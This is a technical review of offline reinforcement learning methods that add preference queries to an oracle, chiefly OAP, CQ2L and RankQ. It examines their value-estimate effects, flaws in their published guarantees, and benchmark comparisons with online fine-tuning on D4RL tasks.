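The preferred action appears only in the policy's loss. The critic trains as in TD3+BC, on targets of the form $r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$, so an answer to a preference query can affect those targets only by changing the policy's action in the next state. OAP therefore corrects the value estimates only indirectly, and it can move them in the wrong direction.

An answer that correctly favours the agent's action keeps that action in use even when the critic overrates it. Under OAP, it also lets the policy move further towards actions the critic rates higher. In the steering example, suppose the critic correctly estimates the recorded action at 5. Its slope of 1 then puts the action 0.45 at 5.25 and the action 0.85 at 5.65. If 0.85 is really worth 5.3, an answer in favour of the agent's action brings an overestimate of 0.35 into the targets of earlier states.

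Yang and colleagues checked whether the looser constraint led to better actions. For one Hopper task and one maze task, they measured how far each trained policy's actions were from the recorded ones and how much value the change added. OAP's policies moved further from the recordings than those of plain TD3+BC or online fine-tuning, and their most distant actions usually had large gains. The gains were calculated with an accurate value function, written with the same symbol as the oracle's. If it is the same function, the test partly measures how well OAP matches the oracle that guided its training. The test also doesn't show whether the critic's estimates became more accurate, because it evaluates only the policy's actions.

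### Removing RankNet, and removing the limit

Yang and colleagues tested two variants of OAP on the twelve D4RL Gym tasks, which use the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. One variant keeps the 100,000 queries but drops RankNet, so states the oracle has not judged get no new label. The other lets the oracle judge every recorded state. The table averages the scores over the three robots for each kind of data.

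| Recordings | Plain TD3+BC | OAP without RankNet | OAP | OAP, unlimited queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random policy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Middling policy | 62.4 | 59.6 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| Training history of a middling policy | 61.1 | 44.9 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Middling and expert policies | 95.0 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| All twelve tasks | 56.4 | 50.9 | 64.9 | 66.7 |

Without RankNet, the agent scored lower with 100,000 correct answers than with none. Most of the drop is in the third row, where the Hopper score fell from 57.2 under plain TD3+BC to 31.6, while full OAP reached 98.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that 100,000 queries are too few without RankNet, but too little information would explain a lack of improvement more easily than a drop. A possible cause, which the experiment did not test, is that the oracle's answers change the targets in some states but not in neighbouring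 ones. The policy network then has to fit two different actions in nearly identical situations, and the action it settles on may be worse than either. RankNet would help by giving similar states similar labels.

Letting the oracle judge everything added only 1.8 points to full OAP. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that RankNet has learned the expert's preferences in most cases. That is reasonable, but the comparison uses only final scores, and RankNet's labels could be wrong in many states where the choice hardly matters. The gap is also smaller than the variation between runs, which is more than 3 points on each average. On Hopper with medium-quality data, the gap was larger, at 92.8 against 82.0.

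The small gain also suggests that a shortage of answers is not the main limit on OAP's performance on these tasks. Even with a perfect label for every state, the average score was 66.7, so most of the remaining gap to expert performance must have other causes, such as the critic's errors or the soft constraint.

These numbers come from five runs per task by the method's own developers. Zhou and colleagues found no public code for OAP and took its scores from the original paper for their main comparison.

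### Spreading the queries out

Online fine-tuning normally begins after offline training ends. Yang and colleagues tried the same schedule for queries, saving all 100,000 until the agent had trained on the recordings. On the Gym tasks, this worked about as well as spreading the queries through training in ten rounds. Spreading them out worked much better on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, and on Adroit, where a robotic hand learns mostly from human recordings. Online fine-tuning showed no overall gain when its live steps were spread through training in the same way.

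They had expected spacing to help, reasoning that a policy is easier to correct early than after it has converged. The steering example suggests another reason. An endorsed action gives the policy a new target, from which it can move another 0.25 before the next round. Over ten rounds, the policy can move far from the recordings in small steps, and the oracle or RankNet can reject each one. This might matter more in a maze, where success depends on a long chain of good actions.

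### A guarantee for the relabelled data

Yang and colleagues also offer two mathematical results about the behaviour policy $\beta$ that made the recordings and a relabelled version, $\tilde\beta$, which takes the preferred action $\tilde a$ in each state. Here $J$ is a policy's expected discounted return, and $\rho_\beta(s)$ is the expected number of visits that $\beta$ makes to state $s$, with later visits discounted. Over all states, these discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at the discount factor used in their experiments, $\gamma = 0.99$.

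Proposition 3.1 assumes that the oracle's answers come from the exact optimal value function $Q^*$. In a version with a finite number of states, it says that

$$J(\tilde\beta)-J(\beta) \approx \sum_s \rho_\beta(s)\left[Q^*(s,\tilde\beta(s))-Q^*(s,\beta(s))\right] \ge 0$$

The oracle always picks the action with the higher $Q^*$, so no term in the sum is negative. The weak point is the approximation. The proof compares each policy with the optimal one and subtracts the results, which leaves a second sum:

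$$\sum_s \left[\rho_{\tilde\beta}(s)-\rho_\beta(s)\right]\left[Q^*(s,\tilde\beta(s))-V^*(s)\right]$$

This accounts for the relabelled policy visiting different states, where it may act badly. Yang and colleagues drop it, arguing that the queries are few compared with the recorded data, so the policy still visits nearly the same states.

A single changed label can reverse the result. In the version of the robot's task with a shortcut in B, suppose each trip starts in A, where the behaviour policy stops. The agent proposes going on, but both policies turn left in B, so no query covers the shortcut. Because the oracle assumes optimal play, it endorses going on. The proposition's sum gives a predicted gain of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The relabelled policy now reaches B, with a discounted visit count of 0.9, and loses 4 there by turning left, so the dropped sum is −3.6. The return actually changes by 2.5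 − 3.6 = −1.1, falling from 2 to 0.9.

There are exact ways to compare two policies without the extra sum. They are known as the performance difference lemma, which *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) states for discounted returns and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) for tasks with a fixed number of steps. For policies that always take the same action in a given state, the discounted version gives

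$$J(\tilde\beta)-J(\beta)=\sum_s \rho_\beta(s)\left[Q^{\tilde\beta}(s,\tilde\beta(s))-Q^{\tilde\beta}(s,\beta(s))\right]=\sum_s \rho_{\tilde\beta}(s)\left[Q^{\beta}(s,\tilde\beta(s))-Q^{\beta}(s,\beta(s))\right]$$

If the formula keeps the old policy's visits, as Proposition 3.1 does, it must use the relabelled policy's own Q-values instead of $Q^*$. In the robot's case, those values are 0.9 for going on and 2 for stopping, which gives the correct −1.1.

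The oracle could instead judge actions on the assumption that the behaviour policy would take over afterwards. Every bracket in the second form would then be zero or positive, so the relabelled policy could never be worse than the old one. Such an oracle would tell the robot to stop in A, but it would miss improvements that need two changes at once, such as going on from A and then turning right.

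How much the visits can change depends on how many labels do. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a limit. Let $d$ be the discounted visits rescaled to add up to 1, and let $p$ be the share of the behaviour policy's visits in which the relabelled policy acts differently. For policies that always take the same action in a given state, his result becomes

$$\sum_s \left|d_{\tilde\beta}(s)-d_\beta(s)\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,p$$

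At a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is 198$p$. The left-hand side cannot exceed 2, so the limit is uninformative once $p$ passes about 1%. In a data set of a million steps, 100,000 queries could change up to 10% of the labels. The real shift in visits may be far smaller than the limit, especially when the new actions are close to the old ones, but a small number of queries does not guarantee a small shift.

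OAP also doesn't keep the number of changed labels small. RankNet relabels the whole data set, which may give the agent a new target in most states. The proof's assumption better fits the version without RankNet, which did worse than plain TD3+BC.

The proposition also does not cover the trained agent, since it compares two policies that nobody deploys. Both the critic and the targets influence the agent, and in the steering example the critic's slope made it settle 0.25 away from the target. If that slope is wrong, the agent can do worse than the relabelled policy, however good the labels are.

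### An error in the guarantee for faulty answers

Proposition 3.2 allows the oracle to be wrong. It uses a faulty value function $\hat Q$ whose error is at most $\tilde\alpha$ for the relabelled actions and at most $\alpha$ for the recorded ones. With $\rho_{\max}$ for the largest discounted visit count of any single state, the proposition says that, approximately,

$$J(\tilde\beta)-J(\beta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[\hat Q(s,\tilde\beta(s))-\hat Q(s,\beta(s))\right] - 2(\tilde\alpha+\alpha)\,\rho_{\max}$$

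In the proof, the expectation stands for a sum weighted by $\rho_\beta$. The last term represents the harm from the oracle's mistakes. In a large and varied data set, no state gets many visits, so $\rho_{\max}$ is tiny and the mistakes seem to do almost no harm. Yang and colleagues conclude that OAP tolerates faulty answers when the data are varied enough.

The proof reaches this result by misusing Lemma A.2, which says that for two probability distributions, the largest difference at any single point equals half the sum of all the differences. The proof uses the lemma to bound the sum, over all states, of the differences between two value errors, replacing that sum with twice its largest term.

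Value errors need not add up to 1, as probabilities do. If the difference is 1 in each of a thousand states, the sum is 1,000, but the lemma would make it 2. The lemma is also misstated for probabilities. It should use the largest difference over sets of points rather than at a single point. If one distribution puts probability 0.5 on each of two points and another puts 0.5 on each of two other points, the largest difference at a single point is 0.5, but half the sum of the absolute differences is 1.

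Without the lemma, the bound is simple. In each state the two errors can mislead by at most $\tilde\alpha+\alpha$, and the visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total cost of the mistakes is at most

$$\frac{\tilde\alpha+\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

The total error does not depend on the number of states. A larger data set spreads the same visits over more states, and the errors in those states add up to the same total.

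A small example shows that the published bound can fail. It has 1,000 states, and each step leads to a random one whatever the agent does, so relabelling can't change how often each state is visited, and the approximation in Proposition 3.1 is exact. In every state, the recorded action gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent's action gives 0. The oracle's estimate is correct for the recorded action but 1 too high for the agent's, so it prefers the agent's action in every state. At a discount factor of 0.99, each state has a discounted visit count of 0.1.

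| | Change in return |
| --- | --- |
| Lower bound from Proposition 3.2 | 0.5 × 100 − 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 49.8 |
| Corrected lower bound | 0.5 × 100 − 1 × 100 = −50 |
| True change | −0.5 × 100 = −50 |

With a million states, the published bound would be even closer to 50, and the true change would still be −50.

The corrected bound guarantees an improvement only if the average advantage the oracle assigns to its chosen actions is larger than $\tilde\alpha+\alpha$. It describes the worst case, in which every error favours the wrong action. If an oracle's errors are scattered, many will cancel out or leave the choice unchanged. The bound also can't cover RankNet's mistakes, because RankNet's scores have no fixed relation to reward and there is therefore no value error to measure. Yang and colleagues nevertheless apply their version of the bound to both the oracle's errors and RankNet's. Their experiments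 with weaker oracles, described later, give better evidence about faulty answers.

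## Which actions should be queried, and can the answers correct the critic itself?

OAP queries the states where the agent's action lies furthest from the recorded one. Zhou, Luo and Huang object that these actions may lie far outside the data. If training then raises the critic's estimate for one of them because the oracle preferred it, no recorded outcome is available to correct the estimate. They call this problem query shift. It does less harm in OAP's usual form, where the answers change only the policy's loss. It becomes serious when the preferred action is used to train the critic, as happens when a developer combines preference queries with a value regularization method such as CQL.

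### How a correct answer can spoil the critic

The simplest version of CQL's penalty lowers the estimate for the policy's action and raises the estimate for the recorded one. The obvious way to add preferences is to raise the preferred action $\tilde a$ instead, so that the penalty becomes

$$\alpha\left[Q(s,a)-Q(s,\tilde a)\right]$$

where $a$ is the policy's current action and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight.

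Suppose the recorded action in some state ends the task with a reward of 5. The agent proposes an unfamiliar action worth 6, which the critic also estimates at 6, and the oracle correctly prefers it. The policy then drifts to a neighbouring action, also estimated at 6, and takes 50 updates to return. If $\alpha$ is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the critic stores each estimate separately, every update adds 0.1 to the preferred action's estimate, which reaches 11 after 50 updates. An earlier step that leads to this state with no reward now gets a Bellman target of 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 instead of the correct 5.4. Once the policy returns to the preferred action, the two parts of the penalty cancel and the estimate stops rising, but nothing brings it back down.

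The same push does little harm to a recorded action. As the action's estimate rises above 5, its Bellman error grows and counteracts the push, and with CQL's usual loss the two balance at 6. The unfamiliar action has no recorded reward or next state, so it has no Bellman error to limit its estimate.

### Measuring how familiar an action is

OAP's distance measure can be misleading because it compares the agent's action with a single recorded action. The data might contain a hard left turn in one state and several hard right turns in nearly identical states. If the agent turns hard right in the first state, the measured distance is large, even though the data contains several similar actions in nearly identical states.

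Zhou and colleagues measure familiarity with a Morse neural network, a model that Dherin, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Morse Neural Networks for Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed for tasks such as detecting inputs unlike the training data. It gives each pair of state and action a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully familiar. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, had already adapted the model to offline reinforcement learning. In their version, a network $f$ receives a state and an action and tries to output the same action. One way to turn its error into a score is

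$$M(s,a)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\left\|f(s,a)-a\right\|^2\right)$$

Training raises the scores of recorded pairs and lowers those of random actions, so the network learns to reproduce only familiar actions accurately. The scale $\lambda$ controls how fast the score falls as the network's error grows. At an error of 0.5, the score is 0.88 for $\lambda = 1$, 0.61 for $\lambda = 2$ and 0.14 for $\lambda = 4$.

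The Morse score reaches 1 in every cluster of recorded actions, however small, so a good action that appears only rarely in the data still counts as familiar. In Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's example, which has two-dimensional actions in four separate clusters, plain imitation settled on an action outside all four, while imitation weighted by the score settled inside one.

### The filter in CQ2L

Zhou and colleagues call their method Conservative Query Q-Learning, or CQ2L. It first trains a Morse network on the recordings, then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores over all recorded pairs. The threshold for a query is

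$$\delta=\mu-n\sigma$$

where the developer chooses $n$. In each round, the program ranks the states by the distance between the agent's action and the recorded one, as OAP does, but it sends a pair to the oracle only if $M(s,\pi(s))>\delta$.

With a mean of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.1 and $n = 2$, the threshold is 0.7. An action at distance 1.5 with a score of 0.3 would be near the front of OAP's queue, but CQ2L drops it. CQ2L keeps an action at distance 1.2 with a score of 0.95. A larger $n$ admits less familiar actions.

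CQ2L uses 90,000 queries and has no equivalent of RankNet. States that the oracle has not judged simply keep their recorded actions as targets.

### What an answer does to the critic

CQ2L trains the critic to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\alpha(s,a)\left(Q(s,a)-Q(s,\tilde a)\right)\right]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]$$

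The first term lowers the estimate for the policy's action and raises it for the preferred one. Its weight $\alpha(s,a)$ is near 0 when the policy's action is familiar and grows as the Morse score falls. The second term is the ordinary Bellman error, with target $y$, which keeps the estimates for recorded actions consistent with the rewards.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt use a comparable weight on the imitation term of a TD3 agent:

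$$\exp\left(\frac{1-M(s,\pi(s))}{c}\right)-1$$

If the constant $c$ is 1, the weight is 0 for a score of 1, 0.65 for a score of 0.5 and 1.72 for a score of 0.

The effect of an answer depends on which action the oracle picks. In an earlier example, the recorded action was worth 5, and the critic valued the agent's action at 9 when it was worth only 3. The oracle picks the recorded action, but, as in OAP, this answer changes nothing because the recorded action was already the target. CQL's conservative penalty removes the error instead. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, each update lowers the estimate of 9 by 0.05. The recorded action's estimate settles at 5.5 and is the higher of the two after about 70 updates, so the policy stops choosing the overrated action.

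If the agent's action is worth 8, the oracle picks it as the target. The penalty then raises and lowers the estimate for the same action, so its two parts cancel. Without the oracle's answer, the penalty would have pushed this estimate below 5.5 too, and the agent would have abandoned a good action. The estimate stays at 9, which is still 1 too high. As the policy changes, the penalty lowers the estimate for its newer action and raises the estimate for the one the oracle picked, which pulls the policy back toward an increasingly old answer. Zhou and colleagues let the weight fade for familiar actions partly to reduce this effect.

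The fading weight also multiplies the preferred action's term, so an answer has almost no effect on the critic when the policy's action is highly familiar. Answers therefore matter mostly for actions unfamiliar enough to incur a penalty but familiar enough to pass the filter.

| Agent's action | Weight of the penalty | Can CQ2L query it? | Main influence on training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well inside the data | Near 0 | Yes, but usually a low priority | Bellman updates |
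| Near the edge of the data | Moderate | Yes | The oracle's choice |
| Far outside the data | Large | No | The recorded action |

In CQ2L, preferences can change which action the critic rates highest, but they do not provide a correct target value. Correcting the Bellman target requires a different kind of feedback, and human takeovers, discussed later, are one possible source.

### How much do the queries contribute?

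Zhou and colleagues tested the filter and the adaptive weight separately on two MuJoCo tasks (also called Gym tasks) and two AntMaze tasks. On MuJoCo, the adaptive weight helped, while the filter made little difference. They attribute this to frequent rewards, which make Bellman updates reliable, and to data that cover these simple robots' states well. On AntMaze, where rewards are rare and the data leave large gaps, the filter mattered more. They suggest endorsed actions near the data can connect parts of different recorded routes, which helps an agent reach a distant goal.

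These tests examine how CQ2L uses the answers to its queries, not how much the answers help. A method from the same group provides a rough check because it also adapts CQL's penalty to each state but uses no preference queries. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the penalty where the policy already gives the recorded action a high enough probability. It also applies the penalty selectively, using either the highest-return trajectories or the recorded actions that a separately trained value function rates as better than average. The table shows average D4RL scores after offline training.

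| Method | Preference queries | Nine MuJoCo tasks | Six AntMaze tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CQL | 0 | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| CQL as adapted by Luo and colleagues | 0 | 90.2 | 67.8 |
| CQ2L | 90,000 | 91.4 | 75.8 |

On MuJoCo, a method that makes no human queries achieves nearly all of CQ2L's gain over plain CQL. On AntMaze, CQ2L leads that method by an average of 8 points, but much of the lead comes from one of the two largest mazes, where it scored 73.2 against 35.8. On the other five tasks its average lead is about 2 points, and on one of the smallest mazes it scored 62.8 against 80.2. The two methods also select data differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the queries. It does show that a large improvement over CQL is weak evidence for the value of preferences. CQ2L's scores are also competitive with those of online fine-tuning, which the next section examines.

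Zhou and colleagues also combined OAP with CQL, and performance fell substantially. Query shift would explain the drop, because OAP favors distant actions and CQL's penalty then raises their estimates. RankNet could also be responsible, since a wrong label does more harm in the critic's loss than in a soft constraint on the policy. The result also depends on how faithfully they rebuilt OAP without its original code.

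### Should the least familiar actions go unqueried?

The filter prevents CQ2L from ever asking about the least familiar actions. The critic's estimates are least reliable for these actions, so an answer about one of them could be the most informative. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same conflict in a related setting, where choosing good questions calls for exploration but learning from fixed data calls for caution.

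Yang and colleagues found large gains for OAP's most distant actions, which is evidence against a strict filter. CQ2L might have blocked the queries that led to some of those actions, but it would not have blocked all of them, because an action can be far from one recorded action and close to others.

The best argument for the filter is that endorsing an action doesn't show the agent what to do next. Suppose the delivery robot's recordings never reached state B. An oracle that assumes optimal play might correctly prefer continuing from A, but the robot would arrive in B with no data about either turn. Near the edge of the data, an endorsed action is more likely to lead to states that appear in other recordings.

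Developers can ease the conflict by being bold in choosing questions and cautious in choosing actions. Sim-OPRL, the method that Pace and colleagues propose, learns a model of the environment from the recordings, simulates trajectories in it and has a person compare them. It picks trajectories that might plausibly come from the best policy, even if the evidence for them is thin. When it selects the final policy, it subtracts two penalties from the estimated reward $\hat R$ of each trajectory $\tau$:

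$$\hat R(\tau)-u_R(\tau)-u_T(\tau)$$

The first penalty measures uncertainty about the reward, and the second measures uncertainty about how the environment behaves. Even if a person rates an unfamiliar trajectory highly, the agent will still avoid it if the model's predictions of those events are too uncertain. In CQ2L, by contrast, a favourable answer immediately removes the pressure against the action. However, Sim-OPRL relies on simulation, so a poor model may show the judge events that would never happen.

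Other methods for offline preference learning draw their queries from the recorded data. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes wasted queries to poor exploration and to policies that exploit errors in the learned reward, and it addresses poor exploration by exploring within the data set. This diagnosis suggests that staying close to the data is not enough if the queries are uninformative.

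OAP and CQ2L both rank candidate queries by the distance between actions, which is a weakness because distance doesn't show how much the choice matters. Two very different steering angles may be equally good on an empty road, while a small difference next to a ledge may decide whether the robot falls. Ranking by distance would still send the steering angles to the oracle first. Pace and colleagues found that queries work best when they narrow down which policies could be optimal, rather than teach the learner as much as possible about rewards everywhere. For action queries, this would mean favouring states the agent is likely to visit, where the critic is unsure which action is better and the wrong choice would have serious consequences.

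### Ranking actions without a judge

A critic can also learn from comparisons that a program generates. RankQ, which Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, designed for agents that train offline and then online, needs no human answers. It does need to know which recorded trajectories succeeded. For each action $a$ in a successful trajectory, the program makes four alternatives:

- a noisy copy, $a_\epsilon = a+\epsilon$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 by default
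- a noisier copy, $a_{2\epsilon} = a+2\epsilon$
- a random action, $a_r$
- an action from an unrelated state, $a_p$

The critic learns to rate the original above all four, and also to satisfy

$$Q(s,a_\epsilon)>Q(s,a_{2\epsilon})>Q(s,a_r)$$

In failed trajectories, it learns only that the recorded action is better than a random one. For each pair, with $a^+$ as the supposedly better action, the loss is

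$$\log\left(1+e^{\,Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)}\right)$$

This is RankNet's loss for a pair with a known winner, using the critic's Q-values as the scores. The objective keeps the ordinary Bellman error, which sets the level of the Q-values.

The ranking loss handles extreme estimates better than CQL's penalty, which pushes two estimates apart with constant force. The ranking loss pushes with half that force when the estimates are equal, 12% when the better action leads by 2, and less than 1% when it leads by 5. In the query shift example, 50 updates with this loss would raise the preferred action's estimate from 6 to about 7.1 instead of 11. A critic that learns from an oracle's answers could use the same loss to limit the damage when the preferred action is unfamiliar, although that action's estimate would still rise with no evidence that it should.

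Choi and Xu tested RankQ on a robot arm in simulation. The arm started with a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained it first on 200 of its own recorded attempts, then on 800 new ones. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Task | Before training | CQL, offline only | RankQ, offline only | CQL, after online training | RankQ, after online training |
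| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrot onto plate | 73.5% | 74.3% | 89.7% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| Stacking cubes | 24.0% | 7.8% | 70.7% | 26.0% | 94.0% |
| Spoon into bowl | 20.5% | 16.7% | 47.8% | 25.8% | 80.0% |

Most of the recorded attempts at the second and third tasks failed. CQL treats recorded actions as better than the policy's own whether or not they led to success, which may explain why its offline training made the arm perform worse. RankQ's offline gains show that comparisons can improve a critic before the agent acts again, at least when they use success labels.

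The result does not hold everywhere. In a harder version of cube stacking, with 800 recorded attempts and varied scenes, RankQ's success rate fell from 8.0% to 4.2% after offline training and reached 88.0% only after online training. On the Adroit pen-turning task, RankQ scored 5% after offline training and Cal-QL scored 75%. Cal-QL is a version of CQL that stops lowering an estimate once it reaches a reference policy's value. In the two large AntMaze tasks, RankQ and Cal-QL were about level after offline training, but online training brought RankQ to 91% and 85%, compared with 68% and 74% for Cal-QL. When Choi and Xu dropped the ranking loss at the start of online training, success in both mazes fell to zero.

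On a real robot, each policy tried to stack cubes 72 times. The pretrained model succeeded 31 times and Cal-QL 61 times. RankQ succeeded 64 times with a version saved partway through online training and 61 times with the final version, which is too close to Cal-QL's count to show a real difference. The final version had learned to drop the cube from a height, and the real cube bounced more than the simulated one.

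The choice of comparisons mattered more than the shape of the loss. On the easier cube-stacking task, CQL's performance stayed near its starting point when it was given the same smooth loss as RankQ, and also when it was limited to successful trajectories. RankQ's performance collapsed when comparisons with actions from unrelated states were removed, but removing those with random actions had little effect.

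RankQ's artificial judge ranks an action higher the closer it is to a successful one. Choi and Xu acknowledge that this can fail when similar actions have very different effects, as they do next to a ledge. The rule also always ranks the recorded action first. If a recorded left turn in state B succeeds but an unrecorded right turn leads to a shortcut worth 5, RankQ trains the critic to rate the left turn higher. The robot would have to try the right turn to learn that it is better, while an oracle could endorse it in advance.

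Another way to avoid needing a judge is to let the critic label the pairs. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that samples alternative actions from a model of the behaviour policy and labels the one with the higher estimated Q-value as preferred. Sampling near the data avoids the most inaccurate estimates. But because the labels come from the critic's own estimates, they can improve the policy without correcting the critic's mistakes.

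## Do preference queries match online fine-tuning in the experiments?

OAP and CQ2L both outscore the offline algorithms they build on. The experiments favor preference queries over a weak online fine-tuning baseline, but mostly favor online fine-tuning when the method is strong. They can't show how well queries would work with human answers, because no person answered one, and a trained model's answers might give better results than people's would.

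### Equal numbers of queries and steps

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on 20 D4RL tasks, with TD3+BC as the offline algorithm and five runs per task. One agent trained offline and then took 100,000 steps in its environment, learning from both old and new data. The other received answers to 100,000 preference queries.

| Tasks | Offline training only | With 100,000 live steps | With 100,000 queries |
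| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gym (12 tasks) | 56.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| AntMaze (6 tasks) | 24.6 | 22.6 | 48.6 |
| Adroit (2 tasks) | 70.5 | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| All 20 tasks | 48.3 | 52.0 | 62.2 |

The paper's abstract reports scores 29% higher on average and 98% higher on AntMaze. Both gains are over offline training. Compared with online fine-tuning, the average gain is about 20%. The AntMaze gain is larger, at 115%, because fine-tuning left the agent slightly worse there than it was after offline training.

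More than half of OAP's total lead over fine-tuning comes from two of the 20 tasks, the medium-sized mazes, where OAP scored 62.0 and 54.5 and fine-tuning scored 0 and 0.3. On the other 18 tasks, OAP's average lead is about 5 points. On the Gym tasks it averages 1.7 points, less than the variation between runs.

Online fine-tuning won on five tasks, all of them in Gym:

| Robot and recordings | Live steps | Queries |
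| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 32.3 | 24.0 |
| Walker2d, random policy | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Walker2d, training history of a middling policy | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| HalfCheetah, middling and expert policies | 94.5 | 83.4 |
| Hopper, middling and expert policies | 102.5 | 85.9 |

In the last two rows, OAP also scored 2 to 3 points below plain offline training. Expert recordings already give TD3+BC good actions to imitate, so there may be little to gain from changing its targets. OAP's best Gym results came from Hopper with weaker recordings, where it scored 82.0 against 57.8 on data from a middling policy and 98.5 against 76.3 on that policy's training history.

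### Why the online baseline was weak

In AntMaze the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. After offline training, TD3+BC reached the goal in about 1% of its attempts in the medium mazes. A failed attempt there lasts 1,000 steps, so 100,000 steps allow about 100 attempts and perhaps one success. This leaves almost no reward for the Bellman updates to propagate to earlier states. OAP's agent didn't have to find the goal by chance, because its oracle came from an agent that could already reach it.

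Other researchers avoid using TD3+BC as a baseline in the harder mazes. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, left it out of their medium and large mazes, arguing that fine-tuning such a poor policy differs little from starting from scratch. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that normally builds on TD3+BC but uses another offline algorithm, SPOT, for AntMaze. Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison on AntMaze and Adroit with IQL, a stronger algorithm that trains its critic only on recorded actions. Queries again produced higher average scores than live steps, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on TD3+BC's failure in mazes.

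TD3+BC also learns slowly outside the mazes, since it keeps imitating old data while it explores. De Lara and Shkurti compared agents on six D4RL tasks. Over 200,000 online steps, they added up how far each agent fell short of the best score any agent reached, then rescaled the totals so that 0 was the smallest shortfall and 1 the largest. Agents that used TD3+BC both offline and online, as in OAP's baseline, averaged 0.56. The best combination of offline and online algorithms averaged 0.03.

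OAP has no clear advantage on Gym once fine-tuning gets more live steps. On the nine Gym tasks without random-policy data, OAP averaged 82.3, while Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned agents averaged 78.9 after 100,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned TD3+BC for 250,000 steps on the same tasks, and their agents averaged 83.1. The two groups ran their own code, so a difference of less than a point means little.

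### CQ2L against 250,000 live steps

Zhou and colleagues gave CQ2L 90,000 queries and compared it with several algorithms that took 250,000 live steps after offline training. They also included CPI, an offline method that uses neither queries nor interaction.

| Method | Feedback after or during offline training | Nine MuJoCo tasks | Six AntMaze tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQ2L | 90,000 queries | 91.4 | 75.8 |
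| OAP | 100,000 queries | 82.3 | 48.6 (older data) |
| CPI | None | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| SPOT | 250,000 live steps | 88.1 | 76.35 |
| AWAC | 250,000 live steps | 89.6 | 15.9 |
| IQL | 250,000 live steps | 83.2 | 60.5 |
| CQL | 250,000 live steps | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| TD3+BC | 250,000 live steps | 83.1 | 18.8 |

These are the published averages, except for AWAC's on MuJoCo. AWAC is an older method that imitates recorded actions more strongly when its critic rates them highly. The paper prints its MuJoCo average as 84.1, but the nine scores behind that figure average 89.6. With this correction, AWAC is the best fine-tuned method on MuJoCo, and CQ2L's lead over the best fine-tuned method shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.8. That lead comes entirely from two HalfCheetah tasks, and on the other seven tasks AWAC averages about 1 point more than CQ2L.

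CQ2L and SPOT perform about equally in the mazes, winning three each. SPOT did better in both medium mazes and CQ2L in both large ones. The comparison with CQL may be a fairer measure of what queries add, because CQ2L is a version of CQL. In that comparison, 90,000 queries helped more than 250,000 live steps, by 9 points on MuJoCo and 8 on AntMaze. But CQ2L also changes how strongly CQL penalizes unfamiliar actions, and a similar change without any queries produced most of CQ2L's MuJoCo gain.

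CPI's scores matter most to a developer who cannot let the agent act at all. That rules out online fine-tuning, so queries have to help more than switching to a better offline algorithm would. On MuJoCo, CQ2L scored 1.5 points higher than CPI, which uses no queries. In the four smaller mazes, CPI averaged 87.6 and CQ2L 79.0. CQ2L's main advantage was in the two large mazes, where it averaged 69.3 and CPI 32.9.

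The gap between OAP and CQ2L in the mazes is hard to interpret because OAP's scores are for version 0 of the AntMaze data and the others are for version 2. The version may not matter much, since plain TD3+BC averaged 24.6 on the older data and 22.0 on the newer. But those averages come from different groups, and they don't show how OAP would have done on version 2.

The comparison is also incomplete because Zhou and colleagues report only offline scores for Cal-QL, a version of CQL designed for online fine-tuning.

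### Stronger fine-tuning on the same budget

Luo and colleagues' 2024 method allows a closer comparison. It can start from TD3+BC or CQL, and they tested it with 100,000 live steps on the same nine MuJoCo tasks.

The program prepares the critic before the agent acts. If the offline algorithm made the critic pessimistic, the program first trains a new critic on the recordings without the pessimism. It then lowers the estimate for any action rated above the offline policy's own, so that the policy's action is rated best. Once the agent starts acting, a penalty keeps it close to the best policy found so far. Luo and colleagues call the version that continues with the TD3 algorithm O2TD3. O2SAC continues with SAC, another standard online algorithm, which rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions.

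| Offline algorithm | With queries | With 100,000 live steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD3+BC | OAP, 82.3 | O2TD3, 93.8 |
| CQL | CQ2L, 91.4 | O2SAC, 98.8 |

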